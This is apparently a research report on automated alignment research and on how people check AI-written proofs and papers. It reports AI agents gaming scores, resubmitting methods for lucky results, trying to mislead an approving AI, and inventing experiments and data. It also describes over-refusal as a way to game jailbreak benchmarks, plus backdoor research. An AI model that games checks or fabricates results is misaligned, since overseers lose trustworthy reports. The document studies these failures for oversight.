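| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

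Chen and colleagues closed some of the loopholes from April. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test cases. Before training began, another AI read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests that the agents weren't trying to pass. They kept one benchmark hidden for each failure, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, they used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a scenario to provoke the bad behaviour and another scores the model's worst response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

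Luck explains some of the benchmark scores, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. On a benchmark with 200 cases, about the average size here, the best of 150 equally good methods would score around nine percentage points too high by chance. This estimate assumes independent results and a true score near 50%. This kind of luck can't explain the results on the hidden benchmarks, because the agents had no scores there to choose between.

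### Agents against one-shot human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a training method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

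In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%. Those figures compare the best methods from several agent runs with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Both methods trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it would give without pressure, and they differed mainly in the refinements.

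Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and the results were about the same. But all the agents had first read a survey of published work, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used a single published technique, so even the agents that weren't given an idea were relying on earlier human research. Human direction had helped April's agents. The nine made much more progress when each got a different, vague suggestion about where to start than when all nine started without one.

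A later test used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found a set of some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of it in the released model. This result is more encouraging than April's attempt on a production model, but the agent had spent that time improving its score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final figure. The audit also covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

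### Writing the paper before the result

A score shows that something worked but not why. Once an agent has a good result, it can make up a convincing explanation or present a lucky variation as the original plan. Chen and colleagues therefore made each agent write a short paper before training its model. The paper had to explain why the method should work, cite at least five earlier works, and set out the training objective, data and settings.

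The system froze the text at that point and published it unchanged with the result. Another AI compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the work. An agent that changed its code had to get approval again.

Suppose an agent predicts that its method will reduce sycophancy by teaching a model to defend its answers when a user objects. The score goes up, but the model has instead learned to avoid giving opinions. The agent cannot later claim that this was the aim, so a reader who checks the model's answers will see that the explanation was wrong. A shared scoreboard also lists the other methods the agents tried, so readers can see how many attempts it took to find the winner.

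Freezing the paper does not require anyone to look at the model's answers, and the original explanation may be wrong even when the score is good. An agent can also adapt its explanation from one paper to the next, because it sees earlier results before it writes. The rule keeps each prediction separate from its own result, and preregistration does no more than that for human researchers.

Chen and colleagues also used AI to search the records of all 1,601 runs for cheating. The search found 39 cases (2.4%), which they excluded. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents made training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the search relied heavily on agents revealing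 their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating but warns that this approach may not work with future models.

### When two measures disagree

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods with different ranks on the scoreboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
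|---|---|---|
| Petri score, untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Petri score, method near the bottom of the scoreboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Petri score, method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Petri score, winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Benchmark gap closed by the winner | 82% | 79% |
| Share of the way from the untrained score to a perfect 1 | 28% | 86% |

The two winners had similar benchmark scores, 82% and 79%, but one removed most of the bad behaviour that Petri could provoke and the other removed only about a quarter. On deception, the winning method did no better than one from the middle of the scoreboard.

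Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the small gain above the middle. The benchmarks may not have been able to teach the models anything more, or the small models may have been close to their limit. The gains may also have continued too slowly to detect. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, which is too few to tell. Petri may also be wrong where it disagrees with the benchmarks. It depends on one AI to invent the scenarios and another to judge them, and Chen and colleagues accept that, like the benchmarks, it only approximates how a model will behave in real use.

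### The work of choosing a score

Wen and colleagues concluded in April that the main difficulty in alignment research used to be proposing and testing ideas, but is becoming the design of evaluations. People can check a good evaluation once and then use it on hundreds of methods, which saves a lot of work, but any fault in it will affect every result.

The August experiments show how many decisions go into a score. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure, and on a third it made the model worse (−12%). It closed 69% on a fourth, which was the hidden benchmark from the main experiment. If the researchers had relied on that hidden benchmark alone, the method would have looked like a success.

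A score can also reward a model for becoming useless. The easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse nearly everything, so in some experiments Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In a week-long run that targeted ten failures at once in a larger model, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap but made the model refuse too much, and the best acceptable method closed 22%. Chen and colleagues also had to check for nonsense, because a model that produces only nonsense produces no harmful answers.

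The researchers could add these checks because they had anticipated the problems. Their check on general ability was less sensitive. It tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and it rejected a method only if the drop in score was too large to be chance. With a few hundred questions per test, a drop could reach about 11 to 13 points before a method failed. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that the methods preserved general capability, and the revised version states that they "largely" preserved it.

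Someone also has to check the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each one to make sure the answers were correct and the test provoked the right behaviour. This catches widespread errors but can miss rarer ones. If 5% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong answers about 28% of the time.

Researchers at Arcadia Impact ran into similar difficulties in three of their own projects, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each, a team of four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and typically produced a couple of hundred submissions. In the first project, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done valuable work. The researchers then copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were trying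 to do. One agent had decided the score was mostly noise and was submitting near-duplicates until one scored well by chance. It said it would have stopped much sooner if it hadn't been competing with the others.

In the third project, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and AI judges scored the drafts. The same text could get 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so the agents kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, and the agents mostly ignored requests to try something else. The instructions had told them to argue for a fixed conclusion, which may have made this behaviour more likely. But the researcher was also too pessimistic about a repeat of the project, dismissing it entirely even though some agents had spent part of it doing real research.

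The second project went best, even though its score was useless. The agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and make it survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then invented harder tests, improved their methods against those and found a technique that worked. A repeat went much the same way. Arcadia's researchers think the agents did better because they could no longer try to raise the score and had to pursue the actual goal. Two runs of a single task can't establish that, but they do show that agents don't always need a better score to do good research.

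### How far the answer to Bowkis and colleagues reaches

Chen and colleagues reply directly to the argument that flawed human judgement will let errors through. They accept this danger for work that people judge poorly, but consider their own task comparatively safe to automate. In their first version, they reasoned that fixes are judged by an objective benchmark, not a fallible human. In the revised version, they no longer call the benchmarks objective, and argue that fixes are judged by benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, "rather than open-ended human judgment".

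The revised claim is easier to defend. People wrote many of the test cases, decided what counted as a correct answer and chose which failures to include. On some benchmarks, an AI judge grades the responses. Fixing these choices in advance helps because an agent can't use a persuasive write-up to get a poor method past a hidden test. For a narrow question, such as whether a method reduces sycophancy on certain tests, this addresses much of the worry that reviewers will approve whatever sounds convincing.

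Even if a model had a perfect score on all ten failures, a developer deciding whether to release it would still have to judge whether those ten cover the important dangers, whether the model behaves as well when nobody is testing it, and whether the improvement will last. Bowkis and colleagues consider judgements of this kind hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to check.

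They also point out that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in earlier models, so agents have no score to improve. Their proposals include a system that would automatically build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure, and a model that would be trained on what happened in earlier generations to predict which failures will appear in the next one.

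Such tools would save people more work, but they would also let AI decide more of what gets measured. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws in AI-designed measures to be harder to spot. Arcadia's backdoor project is a small piece of evidence that agents can design useful tests. Its researchers could check the outcome by training the model further and seeing whether the backdoor remained. A test for a danger that has not yet appeared in any model would be much harder to check.

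## What do experts find when they check AI proofs and papers?

Leike's case for delegating research assumes that checking work takes far less effort than doing it. Mathematics should be one of the best fields for testing this, because mathematicians nearly always agree eventually on whether a proof is valid. Validity is less clear-cut in machine learning, but experts can compare an AI-written paper with the code and logs behind it.

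### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then listed there as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to its answers.

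The team had too few experts to read 700 proofs, so it narrowed them down in stages. An AI checker built into Aletheia read the proofs, which were in ordinary mathematical prose, and passed 212 as possibly correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, then went through those quickly and kept 27, accepting some wrong calls so that fewer answers would need close review. Specialists examined the 27 closely, asked outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a correct result was new, and kept 13.

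| Final verdict on the 212 answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid proof, but of a misread problem | 50 |
| Valid answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Excluding ambiguous answers, 68.5% of those the AI checker passed were wrong. People had to check about 15 candidates for each one that answered the intended question. The filters may also have discarded some good answers. The AI checker rejected 488, too many for the team to review, so nobody knows how many were correct.

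### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

Among the technically correct answers, answers to misread problems outnumbered real solutions by almost four to one. Aletheia usually misread a problem because it had not been told a convention that the website explained. For example, "convolution" can mean different ways of combining two functions of whole numbers. In additive convolution, the value at 12 comes from pairs of numbers that add up to 12, and in Dirichlet convolution it comes from pairs that multiply to 12. A correct proof about one kind may not answer a question about the other.

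In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then worked out that Erdős had misstated it there.

Five of the 13 surviving answers seem to be new, though three of those settle only part of a problem. The other eight were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had located five of these solutions and rediscovered the other three independently. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five new answers would make a research paper on its own, and that some were about as hard as an exercise for graduate students.

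The team at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell as they searched the literature and showed the solutions to outside experts. Together, searching the literature and working out the intended meaning of each problem took longer than any other step. Old solutions can be very hard to find. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the problems, though its authors seem not to have noticed. Another problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

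A model may reproduce such a solution from its training data without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not copied the three rediscovered solutions directly, but the logs can't rule out that it had learned them in training.

People who argue that AI accelerates mathematics usually point to a result that AI reached faster than a person would have. Feng and colleagues warn that this leaves out the time people spend reading wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. They give no total for the hours that experts spent, but they expect the balance between time saved and time spent to improve.

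Aletheia's answers date from December 2025, and AI has since become far better at mathematics, so current systems would probably produce a much smaller share of invalid proofs. Misreadings may be more persistent, because a better prover still has to answer the question Erdős meant, and for problem 75 the published text did not help identify it.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Polished writing makes no difference to the result. If a step subtly assumes the conclusion, as in the AI proofs that frustrated Demski, the kernel rejects the proof.

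Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, that when a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. They add that somebody still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem, whether the result is new and whether it matters.

Translation into the formal language can introduce errors that are easy to miss. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 by default. Suppose a mathematician conjectures that two sequences of natural numbers, *a* and *b*, are equal infinitely often, and somebody translates this as "*a* − *b* = 0 infinitely often". In Lean, the translated statement is true whenever *a* ≤ *b* infinitely often, which might be obvious. An AI could prove it in a few lines and the kernel would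 accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be open.

An AI agent can settle a formal statement without clearly solving the problem it represents. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the agent settled nine statements, drawn from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems. One of the others concerns the "density" of a set, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Density has several definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third.

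Feng and colleagues point out that formal checking would not have helped with any of their main difficulties, which were misread problems, forgotten solutions and unacknowledged borrowing. Some sound proofs will also fail formal checking because Lean's libraries contain only a small part of published mathematics, so an AI may have to rebuild standard results in Lean before it can use them. These failures are inconvenient, but they don't mislead anyone the way a wrong proof that passes does.

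### Harder problems, with no wrong proofs to read

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked ones whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

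At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra and larger budgets. These brought the total to five conjectures and the computing bill to more than $220,000. OpenAI has since released a newer model in the same line, so the result of two out of 68 may already be out of date.

GPT-6 Astra ran out of budget on the other 66 conjectures without producing a proof that passed, so nobody had to read a wrong proof. Aletheia's graders had to read 137 wrong proofs.

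A program called Comparator checks each submission against a trusted copy of the conjecture and requires the statement, and every definition it depends on, to be identical. Otherwise, an agent could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, which would be a formal version of reward hacking. Comparator also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, separately from the agent's own computer.

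The statements require expert work. Fifty of them came from an existing public library, and when the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation against the original problem. He had to do this only once, and any number of models could then attempt the conjectures.

The First Proof project shows how much work human grading takes. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems' proofs were in ordinary prose, and thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this work has to be repeated for every new system. However, the referees could also judge whether a proof was original, clear and properly credited, and could ask for corrections to a nearly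 correct one.

AI has also settled much more famous problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. That conjecture says that if a map made of polynomials meets a certain condition on its derivatives, another polynomial map can undo it. Checking a counterexample takes only routine calculation to confirm that the map meets the condition and sends two different points to the same place. This case is about as favourable to Leike's argument as research gets, since mathematicians had looked for an answer for decades.

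Bloom used to object to treating his website as a test of AI, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only standard methods. He and Adamczewski now describe the unit distance result and two others as a watershed. In January, Feng and colleagues concluded that AI was picking "low-hanging fruit" among the Erdős problems, which was fair at the time but no longer describes the best systems.

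### Proved but not yet understood

The oldest problem that GPT-6 Astra settled is one Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections of members have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

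The Lean check leaves no real doubt that the result is true, but the proof doesn't show how many numbers are needed to reach a given fraction. Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably show this. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found that version more natural.

A formal statement can also contain less than the argument behind it. For another problem, the Lean proof establishes only that a function with a certain property exists, whereas the argument appears to identify a particular one, which somebody who read only the verified statement would miss. GPT-6 Astra also proved one conjecture four times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three different arguments among the proofs. They write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" the solutions, and regard Bloom's explanations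 as placeholders until experts write full papers.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, complained more broadly in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm the field by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that mathematicians want to understand, and that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

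A true theorem is often useful even if nobody understands it. An engineer can rely on a verified bound without following its proof. Understanding matters more when people need to decide what to try next, or whether a theorem's assumptions hold in some real situation. For example, people could not use Lean to check whether a real AI system meets the assumptions of a safety theorem about an idealised one.

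Formal checking can verify real software, but it has limits. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying a single program, seL4, which is the core of an operating system. AI that writes formal proofs could make this kind of verification take much less work.

But each proof would cover only the exact claim it proves. Suppose an AI proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program does only one thing at a time. The proof would not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or whether the program does what its users want. Wentworth's client, who cannot rule out security holes, could use such proofs to rule out some kinds completely, but would still have to know which kinds to ask about.

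### Faults that a finished paper hides

An experimental paper has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. Its conclusions depend on which data the researcher used, which measure they chose and which runs they kept, and readers have to take much of this on trust. In 2025, Luo and colleagues looked for four faults of this kind in two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and caught both choosing experiments by their test results. They invented a task for the systems, learning a hidden rule about strings of symbols, so that they could control the correct answers.

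They first examined how the systems chose benchmarks, because a system that picks easy test sets can make a weak method look strong. The AI Scientist v2 could choose among test sets at five levels of difficulty. It chose the easiest level 18% of the time when it had no information about earlier results, and 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four test sets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

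The next fault was data leakage, where a model learns from the test answers during training. To detect it, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong at random, so that a valid method could not score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It got these scores by replacing the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had made up, not through leakage, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement.

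Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally good measures of success that disagreed by design, to test whether the systems would report the more favorable one. Agent Laboratory mostly chose according to the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the more favorable one. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and made up its own. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but a reader of the papers could not have known how the measure was chosen.

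The researchers tested for selective reporting using sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst. They reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged, so the weakest experiment now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest experiment before this change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

Luo and colleagues tested what an auditor needs to catch these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, sometimes planting the fault by hand. Half of the projects contained it, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

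| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Misuse of measures | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70% |

Leakage shows the largest gain, which makes sense because the code records which data the model trained on, while a paper can describe a proper split that never happened. Even with all the materials, the auditor missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 out of 1,000 papers had a fault, the auditor would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound papers, and a person would have to sort through all 348.

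These rates are probably out of date, because the AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini in this study, and both that model and the auditor are far weaker than current ones. A stronger auditor should learn more from the logs, but it cannot learn much more from a paper that omits the relevant facts.

### The developers of Jr. AI Scientist check its papers

Beel and colleagues (2025) had already analysed the failures of the first version of The AI Scientist from the outside. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built their own system, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* also describes what went wrong during development. Jr. AI Scientist works somewhat like a new research student. It receives a published paper with its code, proposes an improvement, runs experiments until the result beats the original, and writes a paper. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025,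 wrote the code.

The system produced 18 papers, six from each of three published ones. For each published paper, a team member who knew it well picked the best of the six, and the team then checked the three chosen papers against the code and result files. The team found no citations of nonexistent works and no training on test data. But all three papers had some mixture of irrelevant citations, vague descriptions of the method and claims that their figures did not support. One described a step that was in the code but never switched on.

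Two of the three papers described experiments that were never run, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. The invented experiments were supporting analyses rather than main results, which Miyai and colleagues think makes them especially hard to catch. The headline numbers were real, and a reviewer checking a paper quickly will naturally start with those.

During development, an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The writing agent added invented ablation results, and the draft's review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a clear, well-organised summary of the experiments that had actually been run helped more, but didn't eliminate the problem.

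Another false result involved no fabrication. One of the published papers was about recognising unfamiliar images, which belong to none of the categories a model was trained on. Researchers in that area usually run the test on batches of familiar images first, then on batches of unfamiliar ones. Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly proposed methods that adjusted each image's score using the rest of its batch. Because each batch held only one kind of image, the adjustment leaked information about the right answer into the score. In real use, the two kinds would arrive mixed together and the improvement would not hold.

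The code ran without errors and the score really did go up, so neither rerunning the code nor comparing it with the paper would have exposed the mistake. Catching it required knowing how the field arranges its tests. Miyai and colleagues say that a human expert would see the mistake at once, and they expect such mistakes to continue even as coding agents improve. Current models may well avoid this one, but it is harder to say whether they have learned the unwritten conventions of every small field. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might not know those conventions either.

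A $200-a-month subscription was enough to run the system on two projects at a time. Only about one idea in ten worked, and people had to spend time rejecting some of the others. To make sure a finished paper contained no invented results, someone who knew the subject had to go through the files for every experiment.

### Which errors reviewers catch, and with what

More recent systems still have these faults. Human reviewers checked every claim in papers by FARS, an automated research system described in June 2026, against the code, logs and raw outputs. They found methods that did not match the code, numbers with no traceable origin and references to works that do not exist (*FARS*, 2026). They nearly always treated these as violations, but usually recorded softer problems only as weaknesses.

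*FARS* describes the severe errors as reliably caught. That may be true, but an audit of naturally occurring errors cannot establish it, because nobody has a complete list of the errors to compare with what the reviewers found. Measuring how much reviewers miss requires planting errors, as Luo and colleagues did for some of their faults, but people can plant only mistakes they already understand.

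Some of this checking can be automated. *ScientistOne* (2026) sets out four checks for a finished AI paper. They compare its reported score with the evaluator's output, look for rule-breaking in the code, compare the description of the method with the code, and check the bibliography. *ScientistOne* deliberately limits the checks to kinds of claim that are practical to verify. Harmless simplification is allowed, so a paper fails the method check only if the method it describes is fundamentally different from the one in the code.

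The effort it takes to catch an error depends mostly on which materials a reviewer needs and how much they must already know.

| Kind of error | What exposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step in a proof | A formal version of the proof | Computing time, and sometimes rebuilding known results in Lean |
| Proof of the wrong statement | The original problem and its conventions | A specialist's time, once for each problem |
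| Result that is already known | The literature, including obscure parts of it | A long search, often with outside experts |
| Invented number or experiment | Result files and logs | Tracing each claim to a file |
| Selective reporting | Logs of every run, including the dropped ones | Reading far more than the paper |
| Improvement that comes from a faulty test | The code | A reviewer who knows the field's conventions |
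| Conclusion that goes beyond the results | The results and the purpose of the study | Expert judgement, which may differ between experts |

Access to logs and code helps most with the middle rows of this table, where the paper doesn't match the files. It helps much less with the last row. In the lie-detector example, the assistant recommended a probe that barely beat chance on the lies the safety team cared about. Every number was right. If the code also matched the description and the references were all real, the paper would pass all four checks in *ScientistOne*, and a reviewer would still have to notice that the probe is useless as a monitor.

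## Can reviewers keep up with the volume, and can AI reviewers help?

Tracing a paper's claims to its files or searching for an old proof takes an expert's time, and AI can produce papers much faster than universities and companies can add experts. Reviewers who could catch most errors in a paper by reading it carefully may have too many papers to read any of them carefully. AI reviewers could do the checking that human reviewers don't have time for, if they are good enough.

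### One journal's submissions

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. In *More Versus Better* (2026), four of its editors, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, analysed the 6,957 papers submitted between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews.

The editors measured AI use with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. In an independent test, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed 0.5% to 4% of AI texts. Pangram can still be wrong about a particular paper, so the editors report only overall patterns. They mainly scored abstracts, after checking a sample of 230 full manuscripts to see whether abstracts were a reasonable guide on average.

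Pangram only detects AI writing, so a paper would count as human if an agent ran the whole analysis and a person wrote it up. The editors used AI to write code, outline sections and find better phrasing for their own article, which scored 8.8% on Pangram.

The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as the time before ChatGPT. If AI was already adding papers that year, the increase over the pre-ChatGPT level is larger than 42%.

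Papers with AI scores below 15% became less common while those with higher scores multiplied, and the editors conclude that AI accounts for nearly all the growth. That doesn't quite follow, because when an author uses AI to polish a paper they would have submitted anyway, the paper moves into the higher-scoring group without adding to the total.

The editors' comparison of business schools is better evidence. In 2005, a ranking began counting the papers that schools published in a short list of journals, and some schools responded by publishing much more in them. The editors matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before the ranking. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded increased their submissions more than the others did, by about one paper per school every ten months. Nearly all of that increase came from papers with AI scores above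 15%, and their number of low-scoring papers hardly changed. The high-scoring papers therefore look like additional papers, and pressure to publish seems to have helped produce them.

Heavily AI-written papers did badly:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
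| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

AI may not have made these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, they no longer found a significant link between AI use and rejection. Authors with weak papers may use AI more, but someone has to read the papers in either case.

The table also depends on the editors' own judgement. It would count a flawed paper that convinced them as a success, so the figures can't show how many such papers got through. The slop that matters for alignment research is work that fools reviewers, but most of the heavily AI-written papers failed at the first reading and only took up editors' time.

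To cope with 42% more papers, the journal nearly doubled its editors, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 papers a year. The journal has kept up so far, and nearly all the articles it publishes still have low AI scores.

### More researchers or more AI?

Submissions can also rise because a field is growing. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, received 15,532 submissions for its 2025 meeting and 30,948 for 2026 (AAAI, 2026). More than 75,000 authors submitted work to the main part of the 2026 conference, and AAAI expanded its reviewing committee to over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous number. The committee grew faster than submissions did, but organisers who recruit that quickly may have to accept less experienced reviewers. These totals can't separate the effect of AI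 tools from that of more people doing AI research.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 9.6% a year over the first eight years, then nearly doubled in the next two. As a rough estimate, arXiv would have received 24,700 papers in September 2026 if the earlier rate had continued, about 15,700 fewer than it did. That difference is nearly four fifths of the increase since September 2024.

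That figure measures unusual growth, not the number of bad papers. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in those two years, and some of the new papers must come from people who recently entered a booming field. Others may be good papers that AI helped someone finish sooner. But researchers were already using AI before September 2024, so the earlier trend may include some of its effect.

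The number of authors is growing, so it helps to compare how many papers individual authors post. A 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, cited by Gartenberg and colleagues, found that on three large sites including arXiv, authors who adopted AI posted 36% more papers than those who did not. More productive authors may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would exaggerate the effect. But the study ended in June 2024, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

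### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each author two new submissions per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit to how fast one person could produce papers, and volunteer moderators dealt individually with the few who far exceeded it. AI has made it hard to say where that limit is, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out a reasonable rate.

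Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave another reason in a statement quoted by Gault (2026). A fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can leave other people's papers waiting for days or weeks. arXiv has seen an increase in papers of very narrow scope, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. It had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, started requiring new authors to get an established author's endorsement, and in May announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

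Rejected papers count towards the cap, because they take up moderators' time too. But a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a team of five could still submit ten papers a month.

The cap helps more when the extra papers come from a small group of prolific authors. If 1,000 people each submit ten papers a month and 30,000 people each submit one, the cap removes 8,000 of the 40,000 papers. If AI instead lets every author write a little more, hardly anyone reaches the cap and the moderators' work keeps growing. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that journals consider fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review. They worry that such fees could burden authors with little money and penalise people who produce a lot of good work.

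### An AI review for every paper

Conferences can ration reviewers' time by limiting submissions, but they might also add reviewing capacity with AI. For its 2026 conference, AAAI had OpenAI's GPT-5 review all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Each paper got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In earlier, narrower trials, AI helped authors through a checklist at NeurIPS in 2024 and gave reviewers feedback at ICLR in 2025.

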